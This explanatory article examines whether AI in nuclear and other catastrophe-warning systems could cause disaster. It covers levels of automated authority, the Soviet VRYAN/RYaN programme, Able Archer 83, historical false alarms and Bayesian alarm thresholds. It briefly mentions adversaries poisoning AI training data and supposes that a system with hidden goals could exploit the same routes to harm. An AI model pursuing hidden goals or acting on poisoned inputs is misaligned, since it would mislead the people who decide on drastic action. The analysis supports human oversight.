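# Could an AI system that forecasts catastrophes become a catastrophic risk, and what oversight would prevent it?

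## What is a catastrophe-forecasting system, and how does a forecast become an action?

A catastrophe-forecasting system combines sensors, software and people to estimate how likely a disaster is, or to detect one, while there is still time to respond. Governments use such systems to warn of missile attacks, and public agencies and companies use them to warn of floods, earthquakes and power grid failures. Interest in adding artificial intelligence to these systems is growing, and so is the worry that a system meant to prevent a disaster could cause one. A warning of nuclear attack is useful only if leaders are ready to act on it, but leaders who are ready to act could also respond to a false warning. Some of their possible responses, above all launching their own weapons, would themselves be catastrophes.

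Nuclear warning has the longest record and the largest literature. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and send orders to nuclear forces.

### Forecasting, detection and decision support

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), describes a hypothetical crisis in Europe. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, and Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles. No missile has been launched, but American infrared satellites detect ambiguous heat signatures of a kind that can precede a launch, and radars in Alaska record unusually strong reflections from the Arctic.

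Software could do several different jobs at this moment. A *forecast* is an estimate of how probable an event is, made before anyone knows whether it will happen, such as a 20 per cent chance that Russia fires within twelve hours. *Detection* means identifying an event that has already begun. If a missile is launched, satellites pick up its exhaust and radars pick up the moving object. An *early-warning system* is any combination of sensors, software and people that detects or predicts a threat in time for a response. A *decision-support system* is software that assesses a situation or proposes options to a person who decides. Here it might show the heat signatures alongside intelligence on Russian troop movements, or list the president's options.

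A warning system can give a *false alarm*, which is a warning of an event that is not happening or would not have happened, or it can *miss* a real event by giving no warning. Errors in detection are much easier to find than errors in forecasting, because a second sensor can confirm within minutes whether an object has been launched from Siberia. There is no comparable check on a forecast that a government is about to launch a missile. If the forecast prompts a response, people may never learn whether it was a false alarm.

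Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that predictive software may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. It may still do very well where physical laws govern the outcome, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land. Agahi makes the same distinction in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). AI may be good at detecting a launch, but deciding whether that launch is a genuine threat or only a test takes political and military context that the software may lack.

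*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how the United States detects and assesses a possible missile attack. Satellites, ground radars and aircraft send data to command centres, where software checks for signs of a launch, such as a strong heat source or a ballistic trajectory. If the data pass a preset threshold, the software issues an alert. Other programs calculate where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and compare its track with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Officers then check the results.

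Hays describes the conferences that follow. Officials on secure lines first assess the warning data. If the launch looks real, they confirm the details and discuss the response in a missile attack conference. If the president orders a strike, officials oversee the transmission of the order in a last conference. An attack from another continent may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and a missile from a submarine may leave only a few.

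### Five levels of authority

What a forecast can do depends on the system's *authority*, meaning what the system may cause to happen without a further human decision. Five levels are worth telling apart:

1. The system reports data.
2. It gives a probability.
3. It recommends an action.
4. It acts unless a person stops it.
5. It acts alone.

The lower three match SIPRI's categories of military decision support: descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend courses of action. The upper two go beyond decision support because the software itself starts an action.

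In the heat-signature example, a system that only reports data shows the signatures on a screen with the radar returns, each with its place and time, and leaves the officers on watch to interpret them. Even this most limited arrangement is not neutral, because somebody has chosen which signals appear and how prominently. SIPRI warns that the way information is presented can lead a decision-maker towards escalation, a move to a more forceful level of conflict, even when the software recommends nothing.

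The same system can also be given the task of estimating a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that Russia is preparing to launch. The figure saves time, but it hides the assumptions behind it. It depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs in the relevant class of cases before any new evidence is considered. No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so there are no past attacks from which to calculate how often heat signatures like these came first.

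A system that recommends forecasts what is likely and then proposes what to do about it. It might rank dispersing American bombers first, or striking the Russian launchers before they fire. Such a strike would be *pre-emption*, which means acting first because one believes an attack or disaster is imminent.

Whether the software reports, estimates or recommends, a human is *in the loop*, meaning that no action follows until a person approves it. If the officer is confused, absent or unconvinced, the bombers stay where they are.

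Now suppose the software sends the dispersal order itself after ninety seconds unless the watch officer cancels it. The officer is now *on the loop*, meaning the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the officer is overloaded and does nothing, the order goes out, whereas under the old arrangement it would have been blocked.

A system that acts alone issues the order once the probability passes a threshold, and people hear about it afterwards. According to Hays, the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for nuclear decisions. Power grids, by contrast, routinely use systems that act alone. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line faster than any operator could read the alarm.

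A real system may have different levels of authority over different actions. The American warning network already generates and classifies its first alerts automatically, while people decide what follows. We therefore need to ask what a system has authority over, as well as how much it has. Authority over an alert is far less consequential than authority over a missile, but it still matters because an alert summons senior officials and begins the limited time they have to decide.

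Saltini and colleagues describe a check on this step. In the United States, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a ground radar. This rule provides *independent confirmation*, a second source of evidence whose errors have different causes from those of the first. For example, sunlight that produces a false reading on an infrared satellite has no effect on a radar. The protection weakens if one program interprets both feeds, since a fault in that program could corrupt both.

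The scale also measures only formal authority. A president with eight minutes left and one recommendation on the screen can formally refuse it, but may not have time to evaluate it. SIPRI argues that AI decision support raises nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions in which people can exercise judgment than by removing them from the process. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it does not flag.

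### Three routes to harm

A forecasting system can contribute to a catastrophe if people act on a wrong forecast, if the forecast changes events, or if the system recommends or takes an action worse than the threat.

Acting on a wrong forecast is the simplest of these routes. For example, the heat signatures could come from an exercise, and the president might strike first because the software rates a launch as likely. A missed threat can also do harm if commanders have stopped looking for anything the software does not flag. Warning systems produced false alarms long before they used machine learning, but AI may make errors harder to trace, because the people relying on a complex model often cannot tell why it produced a given output.

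A forecast can also change the likelihood of the event it predicts. Suppose the software estimates a 30 per cent chance of a Russian attack, and this is a fair reading of the evidence. The United States responds by raising its alert level and sending bombers into the air. Russian radars detect the bombers, Russian officers conclude that an American strike is coming, and the chance of a Russian attack rises well above 30 per cent.

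The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of thirty specialists that February, raises the possibility that states will assume the worst about each other's AI, including that a rival has connected its launches directly to its warning system. A government that believed this might well fire sooner in a crisis, whatever the rival's system could actually do.

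The response to a correct forecast can also cause a catastrophe. For example, a program might correctly forecast that Russia is about to fire a single missile at a base in Poland. Because its designers told it to minimise American losses, it recommends destroying the whole Russian arsenal first, and a president who follows the recommendation turns a limited strike into a general war. The mistake was in how the threat was weighed against the remedy.

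Limiting a system's authority reduces only some of the risks. Software that only reports data or probabilities cannot recommend a disastrous strike, but people can still act on its errors, and its forecasts can still provoke a reaction from the other side.

None of these routes to catastrophe requires an AI system that has its own goals and seeks power to reach them, though much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns such systems. A faulty radar has no goals. The program that printed 30 per cent did its job accurately. The program that recommended a disarming strike followed the objective its designers gave it, which left out most of what matters. In every case governments supply the weapons, the plans and the willingness to use them, and the software supplies one input when it matters most. Any hostility may come from a human adversary. The crisis that Hays imagines, for example, includes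 attempts to poison AI training data. A system with hidden goals could presumably exploit the same routes too.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

A large part of NC3 is secret, and public accounts of AI in it tend to run practice, plans and guesswork together.

Early warning already uses AI in a broad sense. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that AI is used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. According to the workshop report, the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people, to combine data from several command centres for tactical warning. The report says only that the country is probably exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data. It reaches no conclusion about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

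Saltini and colleagues list in more detail what NC3 automates. Algorithms combine raw sensor feeds and characterise threats, and other programs track the readiness of nuclear forces. Software in command centres shows leaders their options and the consequences of each. Once a human has decided, another program can compose the authenticated message that carries the order. None of these programs makes a launch decision. Decision support in the nuclear chain is therefore not new, but the proposals now under discussion would have AI generate and compare the options. Agahi likewise describes current warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

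The use of AI seems to have gone further outside the nuclear chain. Agahi reports that the US military used it in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which shortened targeting considerably. Such conventional uses matter for nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. SIPRI points out that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks.

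Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024, one of several public projects not known to be in service. Agahi says the software is meant to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. This is detection in the narrow sense, and probably the least worrying use, because engineers can test such software against recorded flights.

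The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has a more ambitious plan. Its solicitation *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due on 24 September 2026, is for software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and that also uncovers "predictive threat behaviors". Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally within two. Each output should include a confidence score, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from.

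The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support varying degrees of human involvement, through "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", and direct machine-to-machine links for automated command and control. Its solicitation does not define the three workflows, say which actions might be automatic, or mention nuclear launch. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators short of interceptors must decide quickly which threats to use them against. The solicitation shows what the Pentagon wants from suppliers, but it is not evidence that anyone has connected a forecast to a weapon.

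There is less evidence for claims about the most advanced models. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3, though they say they inferred much of their account from public documents. Their evidence includes Strategic Command's description of AI as central to modernisation, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US government's nuclear laboratories. But laboratory research is still some way from running software in a warning centre, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop observed that much of the American system is currently too old to run modern AI in operations.

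Experts disagree about whether such tools would give leaders more or less time to decide. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, allowing longer conferences among more decision-makers. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions and speed up a conflict. Participants also noted that governments can gain decision time in other ways, which may be more or less risky than AI, and they knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for comparing the options.

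## Has a warning system ever brought a catastrophe closer?

Several times since 1960, a warning system has reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. Some of these reports led bomber crews to start their engines or fighter pilots to take off, but nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon because of one. Nearly all the false reports were errors of detection. The closest precedent for a system that forecasts an attack is a Soviet system that combined a computer model with a worldwide intelligence operation.

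The main American account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015, with many passages still blacked out. Historians have since worked through the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, and some reject the Board's conclusions.

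### A computer model of Soviet weakness

According to the Board, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model compared the two sides' combined military, economic and political strength, which Soviet strategists called the correlation of forces. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer make this comparison without a computer.

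The model had a database of 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. American intelligence never obtained the list, but the elements reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

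The result was a single score for the Soviet Union, on a scale that fixed American power at 100:

- At 70, the Soviet Union had a comfortable margin of safety.
- At 60, it was still safe from an American first strike.
- At 40, it reached the critical threshold, below which it was dangerously inferior.

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB officers had hoped that technological progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had dropped to 45.

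KGB analysts took a falling Soviet score as a sign that an American attack was becoming more likely, because they believed the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Soviet doctrine held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, which implied that if an American attack was coming anyway, it would be better to strike first. The Board therefore describes VRYAN as a program to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive strike might be justified.

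The weakest assumption is that a much stronger America would attack. A comparison of strength cannot test this, and nobody had any evidence on whether the danger began at a score of 40, at 20 or at any score at all. The score could also fall without any change in American plans, because the data included the Soviet labour force and currency reserves. A few bad years for the Soviet economy would presumably have lowered the score towards the threshold.

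It is uncertain what the Soviet leaders would have done if the score had fallen below 40. The KGB and the military would have told them that the country's security could no longer be guaranteed. The Board's text also contains a statement that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of passing that threshold, but censors have blacked out the surrounding words, which probably identified the source. The statement could have described a policy or one informant's opinion. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders. VRYAN had no known connection to weapons, unlike Perimeter, a Soviet system for transmitting launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership.

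The Board suspected that the scores influenced Soviet leaders. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and a model that supposedly quantified the strategic balance may have seemed more scientific to them than it was.

### How the search for warning signs fed on itself

A monthly score could not show when an attack would come, so the KGB also looked for signs that one was imminent. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, made this the service's first priority. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published two of his speeches from that spring. He told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Historians usually call the operation RYaN, the same acronym without the letter for "surprise".

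In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to its stations in NATO countries. Moscow thought that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the strike itself, which left time to notice preparations. Officers had to find out where leaders would shelter and how much donated blood was in stock, and to watch the heads of churches and banks. According to the Board, they had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new, which the KGB had never required before. A later catalogue of warning signs included unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and major transfers of government documents to fortified US National Archives facilities.

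Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle that began with Moscow's belief that the West was preparing an attack. Officers abroad received a list of signs to look for, many of which also occur in peacetime. A blood drive in London, for example, would match the list whether or not a war was coming. An officer who noticed one had to report it, even if he thought the exercise absurd. Moscow was alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more.

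The Board found support for this account. None of the London officers who worked on RYaN believed an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

Such reports were partly a product of Moscow's own instructions. If ten stations each found a match, headquarters might conclude that ten sources independently agreed, when all ten had been searching from the same list.

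The evidence for the circle is uneven. Andropov's speeches and papers from the Stasi, the East German security service, confirm that Moscow demanded the reports. There is much less evidence that the reports raised anyone's estimate of the danger. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered them as routine statements that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The surviving reports, from 1986 to 1989, are thorough and fairly calm.

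*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a collection of Stasi papers with commentary, examines how the indicators of a coming attack were meant to be combined. The final catalogue had 292 indicators, and the East Germans said they could cover 226 of them. Fischer, a former CIA officer, finds no sign that either the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators or weighted them numerically, and no stated number of matches that would have meant an attack was coming. Some of the people running the system saw the danger of misreading the indicators. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer, Lev Shapkin, told the East Germans not to be deceived by false ones. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, added that analysts should constantly reassess whether events really amounted to a crisis.

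### Able Archer 83

Relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared, probably wrongly, that these could reach Moscow in about eight minutes.

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to chemical and then nuclear war. The Board lists several features that may have made the exercise look more threatening than earlier ones: NATO tested new procedures for releasing weapons, messages moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

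RYaN's February instructions had warned that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training, which made such an exercise suspicious. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases that had not taken place.

According to the Board, Soviet forces responded by putting air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and suspending all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft stood ready around the clock to take off within 30 minutes. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried and that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also admitted that it could not judge how worried they were, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale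 preparations for war.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that the danger is largely a myth. He found no sign in Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet-bloc leaders thought the exercise might conceal an attack, or that they considered striking first. They had watched similar exercises in earlier years and understood what those were. In July 1981, Andropov had told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

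Miles also denies that RYaN was ready to warn anyone. He describes it as a research project in which officials were still arguing about the indicators and whether computers belonged in intelligence analysis. About a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a model that had been running since 1979 and reporting every month. One possible explanation, which the surviving papers neither confirm nor rule out, is that there were two projects. Gordievsky described a computer at the Ministry of Defence that weighted military, economic and psychological factors, which sounds like the Board's VRYAN. The unfinished catalogue of indicators, which apparently had no weights, may have been a separate project.

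Miles also points out that Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer, though they often mention the Korean airliner. The National Security Archive has a good answer, which is that Soviet officers generally knew the exercise as part of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of NATO manoeuvres. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer when a journalist asked him in 1990, but named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous NATO exercises. Eight days after Able Archer ended, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from real preparations for aggression.

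Viktor Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet rocket forces, later gave an account that falls between the two positions. He said his forces went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six to eight hours. They knew it was an exercise, he said, but could not completely rule out a real attack.

The documents show that Moscow ordered a search for signs of attack and that some Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during the exercise, but not what Andropov, who was governing from his hospital bed, believed that week. No RYaN report from November 1983 is available, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Miles accepts that papers from allied states are an imperfect substitute. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

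The claim that Able Archer nearly caused a nuclear war is therefore weak. The case that the NATO exercise led Soviet commanders to prepare nuclear weapons for use is much stronger, and doing so would have left less room for further mistakes. But RYaN may have had little to do with the preparations, since Soviet war plans had long assumed that NATO might attack under cover of an exercise.

Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, notes that Ronald Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If Miles is right, a mistaken belief about a near miss helped make war less likely.

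### Five false alarms

Errors of detection are easier to reconstruct than RYaN, because each began with a specific fault at a known time.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected what looked like a mass missile launch from the Soviet Union. Its beam had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway, and the designers had not made the system reject echoes from so far away. The false alarm reached NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Officers there doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

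On 9 November 1979, training data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live American warning system and appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

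A faulty computer chip caused two more alarms, on 3 June 1980 and three days later. It inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so screens showed 2 missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and once again the sensors showed no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, about six weeks before Able Archer, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false. By his own account, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars detected no missiles. The Conversation's *How the world reached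 the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors, but Petrov told interviewers that he phoned them to report a malfunction. Torigian warns that the details remain controversial.

The alarm that went furthest up the chain of command came in Russia on 25 January 1995, when radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders in an attack, for the first time. Specialists still disagree about how seriously he and his generals took the alarm.

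In each case, a second sensor or a few more minutes of tracking could show that no attack was under way. No such check existed for RYaN's central claim, that the United States would attack once it was strong enough, because a month without an attack did not rule out an attack in the next one.

### What can we learn from near misses?

The five alarms all ended peacefully, but this is very weak statistical evidence that the safeguards were good, because the same result would not be very surprising if they were poor. Suppose that each alarm had the same probability *p* of leading to war, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance that all five would end peacefully is then (1 − *p*)⁵. If *p* were 20 per cent, a terrifying level of risk, we would still see five peaceful endings about a third of the time. Even at 45 per cent, we would see them about one time in twenty.

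The sample is also biased, because we can only observe the cases in which no war followed, however likely war was at the time. An all-out nuclear war would probably have left few historians to record the alarm that caused it. Governments may also have hidden other alarms, and the most dramatic stories about the known ones spread furthest.

Other checks still stood between each alarm and a launch. In 1979 the sensor data did not match the computers' warning, and a launch would still have needed an order from the president. If Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as a real attack, his superiors could have waited a few minutes for data from the ground radars, although nobody knows whether they would have. These checks worked because they did not share a fault. For example, a training scenario in a computer cannot make a radar detect missiles. This gives some support to the view that layered checks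 can catch detection errors.

Able Archer is less reassuring. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of American forces in response. The Board thought the officers had acted correctly, but out of instinct, because nobody had given them guidance on what the Soviet activity might mean. The safeguard was one general's judgment. Another general might have matched the alert, which would have given Soviet intelligence real military preparations to report.

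The detection errors also show how a forecasting system could weaken the other safeguards. In 1960, officers doubted the radar because an attack made no sense while Khrushchev was in New York. Torigian suggests that the Soviets may have been slow to believe their satellites in 1983 because they thought an American attack politically unlikely. A forecast of war removes that kind of doubt. Suppose VRYAN's score had fallen below 40 in the week the satellites reported five missiles. The two errors would have been unrelated, since the forecast's came from an assumption about American intentions and the satellites' came from sunlight on clouds. But the satellite report would have seemed to the leaders in Moscow to confirm the forecast.

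## How certain must a forecast be before drastic action is justified?

How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how accurate the sensors are and how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two. It implies that even an excellent sensor will raise mostly false alarms when the event it detects is very rare. How certain leaders must be before acting depends instead on how bad each possible mistake would be.

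### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that whenever officers check their screens, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a real attack is under way. Their satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks. When there is no attack, the satellites raise a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent

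Ten million checks would include 1,000 real attacks, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. The other 9,999,000 checks would involve no attack, but 0.1 per cent of them, or 9,999, would produce false alarms. So only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real.

If a radar with the same error rates is added, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, it will confirm 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones. An attack reported by both systems is therefore real about 99 per cent of the time.

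This depends heavily on the radar being independent of the satellites. Suppose that 10 per cent of the satellites' false alarms also trigger the radar, perhaps because one program interprets both feeds. The radar then confirms about 1,000 false alarms along with the 980 real ones, so a double alarm is right only about 49 per cent of the time. Confirmation by the radar now multiplies the odds of an attack by only about ten, compared with 990 when the radar was independent.

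The base rate matters just as much. If the chance of an attack before the alarm were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single satellite alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time, even though the satellites were no more accurate. Raising the starting probability is reasonable in a real crisis, but whoever supplies it, whether an intelligence agency or a forecasting program, can turn a doubtful alarm into a near certainty.

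American practice during the Cold War gave forecasts something like this power. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) mathematically models how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning, so a tense political situation and one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce one.

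Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with counting sources in this way. Suppose intelligence analysts are twice as likely to predict an attack when one is coming as when one is not. Their prediction would raise the probability of an attack from the satellite alarm's 9 per cent to about 17 per cent, which is still far from high confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors before an attack, so according to Blair, in a crisis it would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

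### The threshold for acting

Suppose a leader believes an attack is under way with probability *p* and has to choose between launching and waiting. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly acting, which means launching when there is no attack. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly waiting, which means the extra harm that waiting does if the attack is real. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of waiting is *pW*. Acting is better when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to:

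*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*)

If wrongly launching and wrongly waiting are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly launching is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent. If wrongly waiting is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, which is roughly the probability after a single satellite alarm in the example above.

*W* includes only the harm that waiting adds, which is mainly the loss of the country's own weapons and of the ability to order their use. It is easy to overestimate by counting cities that the incoming missiles will destroy whatever the leader does. Suppose a wrongful launch does 100 units of harm. A government whose missiles all sit in silos that the enemy can hit might put *W* at 100 too, and so accept a threshold of 50 per cent. A government with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate the next day. If it puts *W* at 5, its threshold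 is about 95 per cent. Forces that can survive an attack therefore let leaders wait for stronger evidence before launching.

AI could change *W* even if nobody uses it for warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a state may decide to launch on warning if it doubts that its forces would survive a first strike. Software that tracks submarines might cause such doubts even if it worked poorly, as long as that state believed it worked well.

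Strategists distinguish two policies for launching before enemy missiles land. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as requiring evidence from one family of sensors, either satellites or radars, and launch under attack as requiring evidence from both. In their model, waiting for the second family typically shortens the time to decide by about five minutes. An American president facing missiles from Russia would then have roughly 15 minutes instead of 20. They assume that both countries require evidence from both families in calm periods but from only one in a crisis, though they note that experts disagree about actual practice. US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh, in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), found that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

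Some insiders thought the warning was too poor to justify either policy. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, objected to a launch-under-attack option in the American war plan. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the country's land-based missiles were under attack. He also pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, which reduces the benefit of launching quickly and therefore *W*.

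War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of a mistaken launch. It expresses doubt that the risk of a surprise attack is significant, because the United States has nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. If this is right, the base rate of surprise attacks is low and waiting adds little risk, so the case for a quick launch is weak.

Each action has its own threshold. Waking the president or telephoning Moscow does little harm if the alarm is false, so even a 1 per cent chance of attack may be enough to justify it. A pre-emptive strike is the hardest case. If it destroyed the enemy's missiles before launch, it could save cities that a launch on warning could not, so *W* is larger. But a mistaken first strike would start a nuclear war that might never have happened, and the evidence is weaker because no missile is in flight for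 radar to confirm. The formula also treats the choice as final. If better evidence is likely to arrive within minutes, a leader has a further reason to wait.

The losses from each mistake are at least as uncertain as the probabilities. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which proposes a similar test of action against inaction, notes that a power law, a type of curve commonly used for the severity of wars, can have no finite average. In that case, there is no expected loss to put into the formula. The formula is useful because it requires a government to say, before a crisis begins, how bad it thinks each mistake would be.

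### Why ordinary testing fails

Engineers can measure a warning system's false-alarm rate fairly well, because every day without an attack is a test. About 3,000 independent tests without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But nobody can measure how reliably the system detects real nuclear missile attacks, because none has ever happened, and the base rate of attacks is largely a guess. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be so thin.

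Barrett and colleagues' model needs the probability that leaders would launch nuclear weapons in response to the most serious kind of false alarm, but there is little evidence for estimating it. For calm periods, they had one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. From that case, which ended peacefully, they derived a range of probabilities that averages one in three. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

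With these inputs, they estimated an average 2 per cent chance each year that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. The 90 per cent interval ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, or about once in 5,000 years to once in 14. The researchers advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

Machine learning has the same problem because, as Su and colleagues note, there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists and concluded that AI warning would need synthetic data, or artificial records of events that never happened. One specialist stressed how much care this would take. A simulated attack reflects its designers' beliefs about how attacks begin. If they wrongly believe that large blood drives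 come before wars, the software will learn to treat blood drives as a warning sign, and it will pass every test that uses the same simulation.

Even good historical data can become outdated. Shaw and colleagues point out that hypersonic missiles and drones could change how an attack appears in sensor data. In June 2025 Ukraine struck five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks nearby, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A program trained on the heat and flight paths of ballistic missiles would probably not have detected the trucks.

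Unlike an earthquake, an enemy who knows what the software looks for can hide those signs or fake them. Shaw and colleagues cite Edward Geist of RAND, who expects AI to make it easier to feed false data into an opponent's systems than to detect such data. A false-alarm rate measured over ten quiet years would therefore be a poor guide to how likely a false alarm is when somebody is trying to cause one.

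Finally, nobody can tell whether a forecast was right if the response to it may have prevented the event. If a program predicts an attack and none comes after the government makes concessions, the program's builders can claim that the concessions prevented it, while critics can claim that there was never going to be an attack.

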